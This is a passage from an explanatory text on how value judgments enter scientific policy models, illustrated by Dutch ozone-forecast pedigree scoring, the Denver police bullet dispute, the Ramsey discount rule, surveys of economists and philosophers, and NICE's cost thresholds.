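The first assumption concerns the step from ozone in the air to deaths and hospital admissions. The forecasters used a relative risk from Dutch health studies, which is the ratio of how often people fall ill or die with exposure to how often they do without it. They assumed that the uncertainty in this ratio was the only uncertainty in the step. All five raters gave this assumption 0 for plausibility, and it became the clearest weakness in the ozone forecast.

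The group's other weak links were the assumptions that global background ozone would stay constant, that the worst weather for ozone today would also be the worst in future, and that emission trends would be harmonised across Europe. The assumption that emissions abroad would be the same in both economic scenarios had the lowest average score, 0.5, but it was not listed as a weak link because the raters thought it had less influence on the result.

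For the growing season, the weak links were the choice of global climate model, the choice of scenarios, the treatment of the carbon cycle and the decision that the growing season was worth reporting. The last is a value judgment because it is a choice about what to measure, and better models would not remove it.

Average scores can hide value judgments, as they did for the straight line. All five raters thought that many of their peers would have made the same assumption, but also that there were ample alternatives and that the choice was sensitive to the analyst's views and interests. The straight line had the lowest score on that last criterion of the 14 ozone assumptions the group rated, yet its respectable average kept it off the list of weak links. Three of the four assumptions on the list scored 1.4 or more on the same criterion, so their weakness was mostly factual. An adviser looking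 for value judgments should therefore check the scores for views and interests separately.

The shape of the relationship between ozone and harm is an empirical question, but until researchers know the answer, someone has to choose a shape. A straight line gives a higher estimate of harm at low ozone levels than a model with a safe threshold.

The Outlook was already in print, so the workshop couldn't change it. Kloprogge and colleagues recommend using the method during an assessment, when analysts can still replace an assumption or run the models with several alternatives. They also want each published result to come with an account of its weak links, like the leaflet in a packet of medicine. The Dutch agency added the method to its *Tool Catalogue for Uncertainty Assessment* (van der Sluijs, Janssen and colleagues, 2004).

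### Sensitivity auditing

A standard sensitivity analysis identifies which uncertain inputs contribute most to the uncertainty in a model's result. It can't reveal whether the model answers the right question. Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2012), in *What do I make of your Latinorum*, proposed *sensitivity auditing*, which also examines the choices that people made when they built and used the model. Saltelli and Funtowicz (2014) published a shorter version with seven rules. Lo Piano and colleagues apply the rules to models that estimate how policies on diet and other habits affect disease:

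1. *Check against a rhetorical use of mathematics.* A large model can discourage criticism by its size alone. Researchers in this field tend to build complicated models even where simpler ones would do.
2. *Adopt an "assumption hunting" attitude.* The results depend on which diseases the modellers include and on how they expect different social groups to change their diets.
3. *Detect garbage in, garbage out.* The auditor looks for uncertainty that someone has played down or exaggerated. Some modellers had understated the uncertainty about what people eat.
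4. *Find sensitive assumptions before they find you.* Modellers often have to fill gaps in data on diet, for instance with another country's figures, and could test how much this matters before a critic does.
5. *Aim for transparency.* Researchers tested European policies on childhood obesity with a proprietary model that the public could not inspect.
6. *Do the right sums, not just the sums right.* The auditor asks who stands to lose and whether the analysis leaves out their concerns. Health evaluations stress costs and pass over the social and cultural reasons for what people eat.
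7. *Perform thorough, state-of-the-art uncertainty and sensitivity analyses.* Most studies vary one input at a time, which can miss the effect of several inputs changing together.

The second and sixth rules are the most useful for finding value judgments, while the others mainly test whether the modellers were competent and candid. *Unpacking the modelling process via sensitivity auditing* extends the rules beyond computer models to any number used in policy.

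Auditors bring their own values to an analysis. The complaint that PISA reduces education to economic growth comes from people who think education has other purposes, and Saltelli had already co-written a critique of PISA in 2017. The complaint may well be right, but readers should treat it as a competing answer to the question of what schools are for. An auditor who acknowledges this still helps the client by showing that PISA's designers had to answer that question too.

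### Can the scores be trusted?

Pedigree scores are themselves judgments, and the Dutch raters often disagreed. The published standard deviations are a rough measure of how much their scores differed. They average about 0.3 for the seven ozone assumptions that the group discussed one criterion at a time before scoring, and about 0.6 for the seven that its members later scored alone, which is a lot on a scale from 0 to 2. The growing-season group scored without discussing each criterion and also averaged about 0.6. Its seven assumptions had overall scores between 0.9 and 1.2, so very small differences decided which of them counted as weak links.

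Discussion may have cleared up misunderstandings, but it may also have led people to conform. Kloprogge and colleagues recommend discussion, with a facilitator who keeps the group from agreeing too quickly. They acknowledge that the results can depend on who takes part and how the facilitator runs the session. When the ozone group ranked its assumptions, for example, the facilitator told people to consider policy relevance as well as influence. This helps explain why the assumption about emissions abroad came second.

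The raters were not very independent either. Some had worked on the Outlook. Van der Sluijs and Petersen, two of the method's three designers, each facilitated a group and took part in its scoring. Only experts took part, and people in both groups found it hard to guess what stakeholders would have assumed.

A proper test of reliability would compare the scores that separate groups gave to the same assumptions. The Dutch workshop couldn't do this because each group had a different indicator. The later journal article *A method for the analysis of assumptions in model-based environmental assessments* (Kloprogge, Van der Sluijs and Petersen, 2011) again illustrates the method with the ozone forecast.

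Defenders of pedigree scoring reply that its purpose is to make people think. Lo Piano and colleagues consider the scores less important than the chance to reflect on what a number is worth, and Kloprogge and colleagues say that they aren't trying to produce consensus or raise anyone's scores. Most participants who filled in an evaluation form found the exercise useful. These are fair reasons to hold the workshop, but they don't justify ranking assumptions by differences of a tenth of a point.

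Kloprogge and colleagues suggest a finer scale, and they publish coloured diagrams that show where raters disagreed, which an average would not show. Each Dutch scoring card also had a space where raters could explain their scores. These explanations may be more useful to a client than the finer scale or the diagrams, because a client can challenge an explanation far more easily than an average of 1.1.

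## Writing value judgments as explicit parameters

Once an adviser has found a value judgment, the next job is to write it as a number that somebody else can change. A ranking of options then depends on two kinds of input:

ranking = f(empirical estimates, value weights)

Experts estimate the effects of each option, and the client, or the public the client answers to, decides how much weight each effect gets. Experts can then revise their estimates after a new experiment while keeping the same weights, and a change of government may require only new weights.

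### The weighted sum

The usual choice for f is a weighted sum, also called the additive formula:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is an option's performance on one attribute, such as cost or safety, on a common scale where higher is better. Each w is that attribute's weight, and the weights normally add up to 1. The x's are empirical parameters and the w's are value parameters.

The formula works only if the worth of one attribute doesn't depend on the level of another. Dawes calls this condition independence in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). It often fails in medical decisions. If length of life and quality of life are added as separate terms, a treatment that adds ten years in a permanent coma scores the full ten years for length. Health economists avoid this by multiplying length by quality. A client can also set a limit before anything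 is added, such as ruling out every option above a certain risk to children.

Dividing the work this way suits what experts do well. Dawes argues that people are good at picking out the relevant information and bad at combining it. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded specific features and then rated each case's overall severity. The ratings did not predict how long patients survived, but a statistical equation based on the features the doctors had recorded did.

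### The Denver police bullets

The best-known use of the formula in a public dispute concerned handgun ammunition. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their round-nosed bullet because it did too little to stop a person who had been shot from firing back. The chief recommended a hollow-point bullet, which supporters said flattened on impact, and so penetrated less, stopped people more reliably and was less likely to ricochet. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others replied that it was an outlawed "dum-dum" bullet that caused far worse injuries. The dispute led to a proposed *Ordinance to Prohibit the use of hollow-pointed ammunition by Denver Police* (1974). There were public hearings, and both sides looked to ballistics experts for support.

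Kenneth Hammond, a psychologist who later co-wrote *Making Better Use of Scientific Knowledge*, studied the dispute with Leonard Adelman and helped settle it. They published their account in *Science* in 1976, and Dawes retells it. They noticed that everyone was arguing for or against particular bullets without separating what a police bullet should achieve, which is a question of social policy, from what each bullet does to a body. As a result, policymakers were making poor judgments about ballistics, and ballistics experts were making social policy.

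Hammond and Adelman first asked the policymakers which effects mattered to them. The policymakers named three: the chance that someone hit in the torso could not return fire (*stopping effectiveness*), the chance of serious injury, and the chance of harm to bystanders. The ballistics experts then rated the bullets on each. The policymakers could not agree how to weight the three effects, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal weights and combined them with the experts' ratings.

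The scores in the table are invented to show the arithmetic. As in the study, the bullet that Hammond and Adelman found scores better than the standard bullet on all three attributes and better than the chief's bullet on injury.

| Bullet | Stopping effectiveness | Avoiding serious injury | Sparing bystanders | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard round-nosed | 30 | 40 | 40 | 37 |
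| Chief's hollow-point | 80 | 45 | 45 | 57 |
| Hammond and Adelman's | 65 | 70 | 70 | 68 |

With equal weights, the new bullet scores ⅓ × 65 + ⅓ × 70 + ⅓ × 70, or about 68. The finding that it is best depends on the three attributes mattering equally. A council that put 80 per cent of the weight on stopping effectiveness and 10 per cent on each of the others would get 73 for the chief's bullet and 66 for the new one, and would side with the chief while accepting the same ratings.

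The standard bullet is worse on every attribute, so no choice of weights would favor it. This was true of the real bullets as well as the invented ones, so the two sides could have agreed to drop the standard bullet while still disagreeing about everything else. Dawes adds that all but eight of the real bullets were clearly inferior to some other bullet when both stopping and harm were considered. Any sensible set of weights would have picked one of those eight.

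Hammond and Adelman report that the city council and all the other parties accepted their recommended bullet and that the police adopted it. This is impressive for such a bitter dispute, but it is the researchers' own account of one case, with no comparison city. The search for a better bullet may also have contributed more to the agreement than the weights did. The new bullet was both safer than the old one and better at stopping an attacker, so people on both sides could accept it whatever they thought of equal weights. Many disputes have no option that both sides would consider an improvement.

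### Getting the weights

An adviser can ask clients for their weights directly, but people often find them hard to state. *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) explains that Hammond had spent years inferring weights from people's judgments instead. In the bullet case, the adviser would show a council member a few dozen imaginary bullets with different scores on the three attributes and ask how acceptable each one is overall. A statistical method called regression then finds the weights that best reproduce the member's answers.

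Hammond's early evidence for this came from clinical psychology. Ten clinicians estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from an inkblot test. Hammond fitted a weighted sum to each clinician's judgments of 39 patients and used it to predict that clinician's judgments of the other 39. The median correlation between prediction and judgment was 0.85, so a simple sum captured most of what the clinicians were doing. He later admitted that he had overemphasised regression, since people may combine information in other ways.

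Some of the clinicians turned out to be relying on signs that had nothing to do with intelligence. A council member's inferred weights could contain similar mistakes. The weights are an empirical finding about how the member judged some imaginary bullets, and the member may not endorse them after seeing them written down. The adviser should therefore show people their inferred weights and let them correct any mistakes.

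If the clients can't agree, equal weights are a tempting fallback, and Dawes gives a well-known defence of them. In one study he reviews, graduate students at the University of Illinois predicted other students' first-year grades, and their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real grades. A formula that weighted all ten pieces of information equally had a correlation of 0.60, and the best possible weights raised this only to 0.69. Dawes concludes that slightly wrong weights usually do little damage.

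That reassurance doesn't carry over to a choice like Denver's, for two reasons. First, grades can show whether a set of weights predicted well, but no later observation could show that a council gave a bystander's safety the right weight. Second, different weights can produce very different rankings when the quantities are negatively correlated. Dawes gives an example in which X and Y are unrelated, and the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80, so they rank things in much the same order. He notes that such results hold as long as the quantities are not negatively correlated. If X and Y are equally variable and have a correlation of −0.8, the correlation between the two sums falls to zero. The weights matter most for options that have survived a first screening, like the eight bullets, because negative correlation is normal among them. A more harmful bullet survives only if it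 is also better at stopping people.

### Weights that mislead

A weight means little unless the client knows the range of performance it applies to. Dawes compares two applicants to graduate school, one with a score of 750 on the Graduate Record Examination, a standard admissions test, and a grade average of 3.3, and the other with 680 and 3.7. If an analyst added the raw numbers, the test score would determine the ranking because its numbers are larger, so the analyst first has to put both measures on the same scale.

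Dawes says viable applicants have test scores from 500 to 800 and grades from 3.0 to 4.0. If the bottom of each range counts as 0 and the top as 1, the first applicant gets 0.83 for the test and 0.30 for grades, and the second gets 0.60 and 0.70. With equal weights, the second applicant wins by 0.65 to 0.57. But if the department had used a test range of 650 to 800, because nobody below 650 had applied that year, the first applicant would win by 0.48 to 0.45. The weights are equal in both cases, but a point on the test counts for twice as much with the narrower range. For the same reason, a client who is asked whether safety matters more than cost can't give a useful answer without knowing how much safety and how much money are at stake.

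Double counting also changes the weights. In Denver, the ratings for serious injury and for harm to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated because both depended heavily on how deeply a bullet penetrated. Stopping effectiveness depended more on the width of the entry wound. Equal weights on the three attributes therefore put about two-thirds of the total on penetration. If the policymakers had combined injury and bystander harm into a single "harm" attribute, equal weights would have put only half on penetration. In the invented table, the new bullet's lead over the chief's would have shrunk from about 12 points to 5.

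Two attributes can be correlated without counting the same concern twice. For example, a council may well want to count injuries to both suspects and bystanders, because they are different people. Listing "serious injury" alongside "suffering of the person shot" would be double counting, because the same concern would receive two weights. In both cases, whoever chooses the attributes has already done some of the weighting, so equal weights are no more neutral than the list they are applied to.

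### The injury rating

A value judgment can also remain implicit in an expert's score. An adviser can test for this by asking whether two experts who agree on every physical effect of an option could still score it differently.

Denver's definition of stopping effectiveness does fairly well on this test because it names an event that either happens or doesn't. Other definitions do less well, including one that researchers adopted for police ammunition from American Rifleman, a magazine for gun owners. It required the assailant to become unable to threaten the officer with a hand-held weapon, and it did not count pain as a contributing factor. Two experts could agree that a bullet hurts enough to make most people drop a gun and still disagree about whether it "stops" them. Ignoring pain is reasonable for an officer who can't rely on it, but it reflects a view about which mistake would be worse.

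"Probability of serious injury" fails the test unless someone with the authority to define "serious" has done so. Suppose that out of every 100 people hit, bullet A kills 30 and permanently disables 10, while bullet B kills 20 and permanently disables 40. Bullet A is worse if only death counts as serious (30 to 20), but bullet B is worse if permanent disability counts too (60 to 40). A ballistics expert who reports one number for serious injury has chosen between these definitions, perhaps without noticing.

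The remedy is to split the score, with the experts estimating how often each bullet causes each kind of injury and the council deciding how bad each kind is. If the council counts a permanent disability as half as bad as a death, A scores 35 for harm and B scores 40.

The definition of "serious" injury may have mattered in Denver. The experts' injury ratings mostly followed how deeply a bullet penetrated, which favours a bullet that flattens and stays near the surface. The opponents had complained that hollow-point bullets cause far more injury. If they partly feared wide, ragged wounds, the ratings would have missed that, and a different definition might have changed the ranking.

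### The science court and the power lines

The additive formula needs an estimate for every x, and experts sometimes disagree about these estimates. In the 1960s, the American engineer Arthur Kantrowitz proposed settling such disputes in what became known as a *science court*. Opposing experts would argue about the facts before scientific judges, who would rule only on the facts and leave the policy to elected officials. Before the hearing, a referee would collect factual claims from each side, find out which ones the other side accepted, and try to put the rest into a form that evidence could test.

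Allan Mazur, a sociologist, doubted whether hostile experts would cooperate with a referee, so he tested this. Citizens in New York and Minnesota were opposing very high-voltage power lines, partly because they feared the electromagnetic fields. The main technical critics were Andrew Marino and Robert Becker, who worked at a veterans' hospital in Syracuse. Mazur wrote to them and to four experts who had argued that the lines were safe, and asked for help listing the disputed facts.

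Only Marino and Becker wrote a list. They claimed that such fields can cause biological effects in people, that the lines' fields are likely to, and that nobody can show any likely effect to be harmless. Most of the other experts called the list vague and untestable, with good reason. "Biological effects" could mean almost anything, "likely" had no threshold, and the last claim was as hard to refute as Mazur's example about apple juice. That claim also put the burden of proof on the lines' defenders, which is a value judgment.

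Marino and Becker rewrote their list. They now claimed that people who lived with the field of a 765-kilovolt line for as little as five years would be more likely to differ from unexposed people in their growth, stress, behaviour, and nervous and cardiovascular systems. They gave example measurements for each, such as height, blood pressure and reaction time. Two of the opposing experts now found the claims specific enough to call them false for humans. A third still thought them almost impossible to judge and asked for the strength of the field, the length of exposure and a complete list of measurements. The fourth did not comment.

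The exchange also cleared up a misunderstanding. The two sides had been in conflict since 1974 with almost no direct contact, and Marino and Becker believed that one of their opponents thought weak fields could not have biological effects. That opponent told Mazur that he did not hold this view.

Mazur calls the exercise largely successful, and the second list is much better than the first. But he published this verdict with Marino and Becker, who were parties to the dispute. He says he acted independently of them during the exercise. The list also left out the standard of proof. Mazur notes that a result is conventionally called "significant" if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5 per cent of the time. A result at 6 per cent would fail this test, even though it might strongly suggest a real effect. He recommends writing the threshold into the claim. This makes the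 threshold visible, but choosing it still takes a value judgment because of inductive risk.

The experts who thought the lines were safe then refused to take part in a science court. One called the adversarial approach "anti-science". Others feared that a hearing would lend credibility to Marino's arguments or contradict bodies such as the National Academy of Sciences. Mazur concludes that many technical disputes are mainly about political goals, and that people avoid a debate they expect to leave them worse off. He thinks a trustworthy report on the facts would still help undecided members of the public.

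He also sets a less demanding standard for separating facts from values than critics of the idea usually assume. Values that all sides share, or that are too subtle to affect the decision, can stay mixed with the facts. An adviser therefore needs parameters only for values that the people involved might disagree about and that could change the decision.

### The Ramsey rule

Some parameters are hard to classify even after someone has written them down. The standard example comes from economics, where analysts have to compare costs today with benefits that may arrive decades later. They do so with a *discount rate*, the yearly rate at which a benefit loses value in the analysis because it comes later. At a rate of 3 per cent, £103 next year is worth £100 now. Many economists set the rate with a formula named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician who asked in 1928 how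 much a nation should save:

r = δ + ηg

- r is the discount rate for goods and services.
- δ (delta) is *pure time preference*, the rate at which welfare counts for less merely because it comes later.
- η (eta) measures how quickly an extra pound loses its worth as people get richer. If η is 1, a pound is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. If η is 2, it is worth a quarter as much.
- g is the growth rate of consumption per person.

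The formula follows from two reasons for giving a future pound less weight. If consumption grows at rate g, people t years from now will be e^(gt) times as rich, so an extra pound will add only e^(−ηgt) times as much to their welfare. Pure time preference multiplies the value of that welfare by e^(−δt). The pound's weight is therefore e^(−(δ + ηg)t), which shrinks at a rate of δ + ηg a year.

The growth rate g is an empirical parameter because it is a forecast, however uncertain it becomes over a century. But it also depends on a choice about what counts as consumption. If that definition leaves out forests and clean air, g may overstate how much better off people in the future would feel.

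Pure time preference is a value parameter, since no observation could show that a person's suffering matters less because it happens in 2100. Ramsey thought discounting later welfare was indefensible. In practice, δ often includes more than pure time preference. Nicholas Stern's review of climate economics for the British government (2006) set δ at 0.1 per cent a year, solely to allow for the chance that humanity would not survive to enjoy the benefits. That chance is an empirical parameter. An adviser who writes it as a separate number lets a client reject pure time preference and still take extinction into account.

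Economists disagree most about whether η is an ethical judgment or an empirical fact. On the ethical reading, it expresses how much more a pound should count when it goes to a poorer person. Future generations will probably be richer than people today, so a high η means that people today should sacrifice less for them. On the behavioural reading, η is a fact about people that economists can estimate from how they save, how much they pay for insurance, or how steeply their governments tax the rich. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, criticised Stern for choosing his parameters on ethical grounds and wanted them to fit actual market returns. The dispute matters because, with growth at 2 per cent, raising η from 1 to 2 cuts the present value of damage a century away to about a seventh.

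Market returns can't determine η by themselves, because the formula has two unknowns. Suppose returns are 5 per cent and growth is 2 per cent. A δ of 1 per cent with an η of 2 fits, but so does a δ of 3 per cent with an η of 1. The two pairs reflect very different attitudes to the future, and they give the same discount rate only while growth stays at 2 per cent. If growth fell to 0.5 per cent, the first pair would give a discount rate of 2 per cent and the second 3.5 per cent.

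Other kinds of behaviour could supply the missing information, but the resulting estimates may conflict. η is a single number that has to describe people's attitudes to risk, to inequality among people alive now and to inequality between generations, yet someone may insure everything they own and care very little about inequality. Even a perfect estimate would only describe what people do. People saving for retirement mostly move money between their own younger and older selves, whereas climate policy moves it between different people. Using the first as a guide to the second is itself a value judgment, and Nordhaus's approach needs it as much as Stern's needs an ethical view of inequality.

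An adviser can record where η came from next to its value, so that clients know what to question. If the report says "η = 1.5, estimated from income tax rates", a client can ask whether the estimate is sound and whether tax rates are the right guide. The client can ask whether the finance ministry should decide the value if the report says "η = 1.5, the finance ministry's view of how much more a pound matters to the poor".

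## Deciding whose values fill the parameters

Nobody can run the analysis until each value parameter has a number. That number could come from elected or appointed officials, the experts themselves, a public survey, or a group of citizens who meet to discuss the question. Governments have mostly turned to economists for the discount rate, while British medicine has tried all four sources.

### What economists would choose

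*Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) provides the most detailed record of experts' own parameter settings. They searched 103 leading economics journals for people who had written about social discounting since 2000 and contacted 627 of them in 2014. They analysed replies from 197, of whom 185 gave numbers.

Drupp and colleagues asked economists to imagine advising an international organisation on public projects that would affect later generations. Martin Weitzman's earlier survey had asked economists only for a single discount rate, and their answers ranged from −3 to 27 per cent with no indication of why. Drupp and colleagues also asked for each part of the Ramsey rule, so readers can see whether economists disagree about future growth or about how much the welfare of future people should count.

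| Quantity | Most common answer | Median | Mean | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in consumption per person (g) | 2% | 1.6% | 1.7% | −2% to 5% |
| Risk-free interest rate | 2% | 2% | 2.4% | 0% to 6% |
| Pure time preference (δ) | 0% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0% to 8% |
| How quickly an extra pound loses its worth (η) | 1 | 1 | 1.35 | 0 to 5 |
| Recommended discount rate | 2% | 2% | 2.3% | 0% to 10% |

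The economists were especially divided over pure time preference. Zero was the most common answer, and 38 per cent chose 0.1 per cent or less, which is roughly the view of Ramsey and Stern. But the median was 0.5 per cent, with a long tail of higher answers, so the responses don't support the "broad consensus" for a rate at or near zero that the IPCC had reported.

The economists agreed more on the discount rate itself. When Drupp and colleagues asked for the lowest and highest rates that each economist would be comfortable recommending, 77 per cent gave a range that included 2 per cent, more than for any other rate, and 92 per cent could accept some rate between 1 and 3 per cent. Differences within that interval still have a large effect over a century. Damage of £1 million in a hundred years is worth about £370,000 today at 1 per cent, £138,000 at 2 per cent and £52,000 at 3 per cent.

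The economists also said how a government should weigh justice towards future generations against forecasts of returns on financial assets. About 80 per cent wanted both to count, and the median weight on justice was 70 per cent. This choice had a large effect. An economist who relied entirely on these forecasts would typically recommend a rate 2 percentage points higher than one who relied entirely on justice.

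A client who adopts the popular 2 per cent rate also adopts judgments that don't appear in the table. Only 36 economists recommended the rate that the Ramsey rule gives for their own answers, and the average recommendation was 1.2 percentage points below the rule's rate. Some economists explained that they had allowed for uncertainty about growth, or for nature becoming scarcer and therefore more valuable.

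### What agreement among experts is worth

Agreement among experts is evidence about a fact because their opinions depend on observations. If people swallowed a hundred times more BPA than toxicologists think, samples of food and urine would probably have revealed it. Observations also give some support to the economists' growth forecasts, but none to their views on pure time preference, because that is a value parameter.

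Their agreement could instead come from shared training, or from who was in the group. Economists based in Europe recommended 1.9 per cent on average and the rest 2.6 per cent, a difference large enough to halve the present value of damage a century away. Drupp and colleagues link this gap to the Europeans' slightly greater emphasis on ethics. Inviting more Europeans would have lowered the average without adding any evidence about the future.

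Averaging also works differently for values than for forecasts. If one economist forecasts growth of 1 per cent and another 3 per cent, their errors may partly cancel out, so 2 per cent is a sensible estimate. But if one thinks pure time preference should be zero and another 3 per cent, 1.5 per cent is a compromise that both may reject. Drupp and colleagues acknowledge that there is no accepted way to combine such answers, and they fall back on a discount rate of 2 per cent because most of their experts found it acceptable. That is a good reason to expect few economists to object, but it doesn't show that 2 per cent is right.

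The best argument for letting experts choose is that they have spent years on the subject and understand what each setting implies. Mintz-Woo (2021) defends a version of this argument in *A Philosopher's Guide to Discounting*. He argues that moral theory rarely yields a number. A utilitarian wants to maximise welfare, but the theory doesn't specify how much less an extra pound is worth to someone richer. He would therefore give more weight to the preferences of people who are better informed about the parameters. However, an expert can pass on much of this knowledge by showing the client what happens at each setting. Once the client understands the consequences, there is much less reason to give the expert's preference extra weight.

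### Asking philosophers instead

Some people think there are moral facts that careful thought can discover. On that view, agreement among philosophers might count as evidence even if agreement among economists does not. Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, put the same questions to philosophers who had written about discounting. Of the 46 they identified, 29 took part in 2016 and 2017. Only 15 gave any numbers, though all but one wrote comments. Several objected that the formula leaves out matters such as rights and duties.

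The median for pure time preference was 0.075 per cent among philosophers and 0.5 per cent among economists. The median for η was 1.25 among philosophers and 1 among economists. Nesje and colleagues entered each group's medians into an updated version of DICE, a model of the economy and the climate that finds the policy with the greatest total welfare. An extra tonne of carbon dioxide in 2020 caused $219 of damage with the philosophers' medians and $227 with the economists'. In both cases, the policy it found kept warming to about 1.4°C at the end of the century.

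The results are so close because the philosophers' lower pure time preference and higher η pull the discount rate in opposite directions. If consumption grows at 1.7 per cent a year, the Ramsey rule gives the same discount rate for both groups:

- philosophers: 0.075 + 1.25 × 1.7 = 2.2 per cent
- economists: 0.5 + 1 × 1.7 = 2.2 per cent

This is only an approximation, because DICE calculates its own path for growth, but it shows that the agreement depends on a growth forecast. If growth fell to 0.5 per cent, the philosophers' rate would be 0.7 per cent and the economists' would be 1 per cent. The philosophers would then put about a third more value on preventing damage a century away.

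The agreement also depends on how one summarises the group. No philosopher held both median values. Nesje and colleagues also ran the model separately for each of the ten philosophers who had given both values, and took the median result. The cost of a tonne of carbon dioxide fell to $112, about half the earlier figure, and warming rose to 1.8°C. The economists' figure fell similarly, to $130. The two professions still matched, but the choice between using the median values and taking the median result mattered far more than the choice between philosophers and economists. Four of the ten philosophers gave values that led to warming of 2°C or more.

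### How NICE divides the work

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service in England on which treatments to fund. In 2005 it published a guide that distinguished two kinds of judgment. *Scientific* value judgments concern the quality and meaning of the evidence, such as whether the results of a trial on younger patients apply to older ones. *Social* value judgments concern what society should want, such as whether a dying patient's extra month should count for more than someone else's. NICE chooses its committee members for their knowledge and experience, which gives them authority over scientific judgments but not social ones.

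Surveys of the public supply some of the social values. NICE measures benefit in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, which multiply length of life by its quality. In a common method for setting the quality weights, interviewers ask people how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with a given illness. If someone answers seven, the illness gets a weight of 0.7. Thousands of people can take part, so a survey can represent taxpayers far better than a committee. But most respondents have never had the illness, and people who live with a condition often rate it less harshly than others do. Respondents also answer unfamiliar questions on the spot, and different wording might have changed their answers.

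NICE set up its Citizens Council to get more considered views. Members of the public, broadly representative of British adults, met in the style of a citizens' jury to discuss a question NICE had set. In 2014 the Council considered how to trade fairness against efficiency. Its report, as NICE summarised it, named values such as collective responsibility, dignity and humanity. Few people would object to these, but a committee can't use them to decide whether to pay £40,000 for one more QALY. The Council also had no power to set NICE's values. *NICE's social value judgements about equity in health* explains that these are ultimately the ones its board endorses, with the Council as one influence among several.

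The latest Council report that NICE lists dates from November 2015. NICE now consults the public through its NICE Listens programme. For one dialogue in 2022, the firm Basis Research brought together 23 people for three online workshops on how NICE could make health care greener. A group this small can explain its reasons at length, which a survey rarely allows, but it can't show how common those reasons are in the country. Whoever sets the question and chooses the briefing material also influences the answer a good deal.

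For years, NICE generally judged a treatment good value if it cost no more than £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY, and only its board could change that threshold, according to The Pharmacist's *Ministers to be granted power to set NICE cost thresholds*. Regulations that the UK government (2026) laid before Parliament in March 2026 let elected ministers set it. NICE has since raised the range to £25,000 to £35,000.

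The UK government justified the change as a way to increase "democratic control and accountability". NICE accepted that elected politicians should decide overall spending in a tax-funded health service. Politicians have a strong claim because voters can remove them. But the government also wanted to balance health against its other objectives, and a patient who can't get a drug may have no way to tell which objective the threshold serves. Ministers also dropped the duty to consult the public when they order NICE to change its methods. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Government to implement changes to NICE cost-effectiveness threshold* (2026) quotes the government as saying that consultation would undermine the principle that the decision belongs to elected politicians, although most responses had opposed the change.

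A minister's authority doesn't extend to the empirical part of the threshold. *Justice, Transparency and the Guiding Principles* (Charlton, 2021) explains that, in theory, the threshold marks the point at which a treatment displaces more health than it delivers. Suppose the NHS gains one QALY for every £15,000 it spends elsewhere. With a fixed budget, a drug that costs £30,000 per QALY then displaces two QALYs for other patients for each one it provides. A minister may decide that this is worthwhile because the drug's patients are dying, but can't change the £15,000 figure by decree.

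NICE has also become less open about its social values. In 2020 it replaced the second edition of the guide with a shorter set of principles. Charlton coded the text of both and found that the share about procedure rose from 15 to 45 per cent, while the share about the grounds for decisions fell from 50 to 32 per cent. The new principles barely mentioned the thresholds NICE was then using, which were £50,000 for some treatments at the end of life and £100,000 or more for some very rare diseases. Charlton argues that NICE therefore fell short of its own standard of fairness, which requires it to publish its reasons. NICE's *Our principles* says that the original document "remains relevant", which leaves readers unsure which of that document's values still apply.

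### GRADE and the patient's own values

Groups that write medical guidelines often use a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which gives two separate ratings. *Certainty of evidence* runs from very low to high and reflects, for example, how well researchers ran the trials and whether the results agree. *Strength of recommendation* is either strong or conditional. It depends partly on certainty, but also on the balance of benefits and harms, what patients value, and often cost.

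Strong evidence can therefore lead to a conditional recommendation. Suppose a drug prevents three strokes in every 100 patients but causes five serious bleeds, and excellent trials leave little doubt about either figure. A patient who thinks a stroke is three times as bad as a bleed should take the drug, since three strokes then count as much as nine bleeds, but a patient who thinks they are equally bad should refuse it. A panel that issued a strong recommendation would be choosing one set of values for both patients. A conditional recommendation lets each patient decide with a doctor.

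GRADE doesn't remove every value from the evidence rating. Panels often rate their certainty that an effect is larger than some threshold, such as the smallest benefit patients would care about, and choosing that threshold is a value judgment. In 2025 a series of articles in the BMJ set out a simpler version, Core GRADE, that still keeps the two ratings separate.

### The case for democratic values

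A government needs one discount rate for a flood barrier, whereas patients can make different choices about the same drug. The philosopher Andrew Schroeder argues that when scientists have to rely on values in work like the government's, they should use democratic values, meaning those of the public or its representatives. He thinks disclosure is not enough, because a reader who rejects a scientist's values often can't work out what the result would have been with different ones. Nor can every member of the public have a scientist who shares their outlook. Someone who dislikes a parameter set using democratic values can still accept it as the outcome of a fair process, much as people accept a law they voted against.

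One objection is that majorities can be unjust. If most people in a country despised an ethnic minority, an adviser who followed their values might give less weight to the minority's illnesses. Defenders of the proposal reply that democratic values differ from raw majority opinion, because a fair procedure would screen out values that no democracy could legitimately act on, just as constitutional rights limit what a legislature may do. Philip Kitcher, another philosopher, looks to what citizens would conclude if they were well informed and took one another's needs seriously. In practice, some of the screening is required by law. NICE, for example, must consider the groups that the Equality Act 2010 protects, regardless of survey results.

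This reply works well for cases of open bigotry, but less well when the people who stand to lose have no vote. Today's voters could choose a high rate of pure time preference and leave the costs to people born in 2100, who have no say in the choice. Many economists would accept that rate, so it is hard to call it illegitimate.

Schroeder also acknowledges that his proposal could force scientists to support policies they strongly oppose. An adviser who thinks the official discount rate is unjust to future people can reduce this burden by reporting the result under the official rate first, then adding the result under a lower rate with a note on who chose that rate and why.

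## Testing whether the conclusion depends on the values

A *value sensitivity analysis* means running the same analysis under several value settings to see whether the conclusion changes. An adviser who reports a result under both the official discount rate and a lower one is already doing this on a small scale. It starts after someone has found the value choices in a model and written them down, whereas sensitivity auditing is a search for those unstated choices.

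### The procedure

The adviser first fixes every empirical parameter at its best estimate. Otherwise nobody could tell whether a different answer came from different values or from a different forecast.

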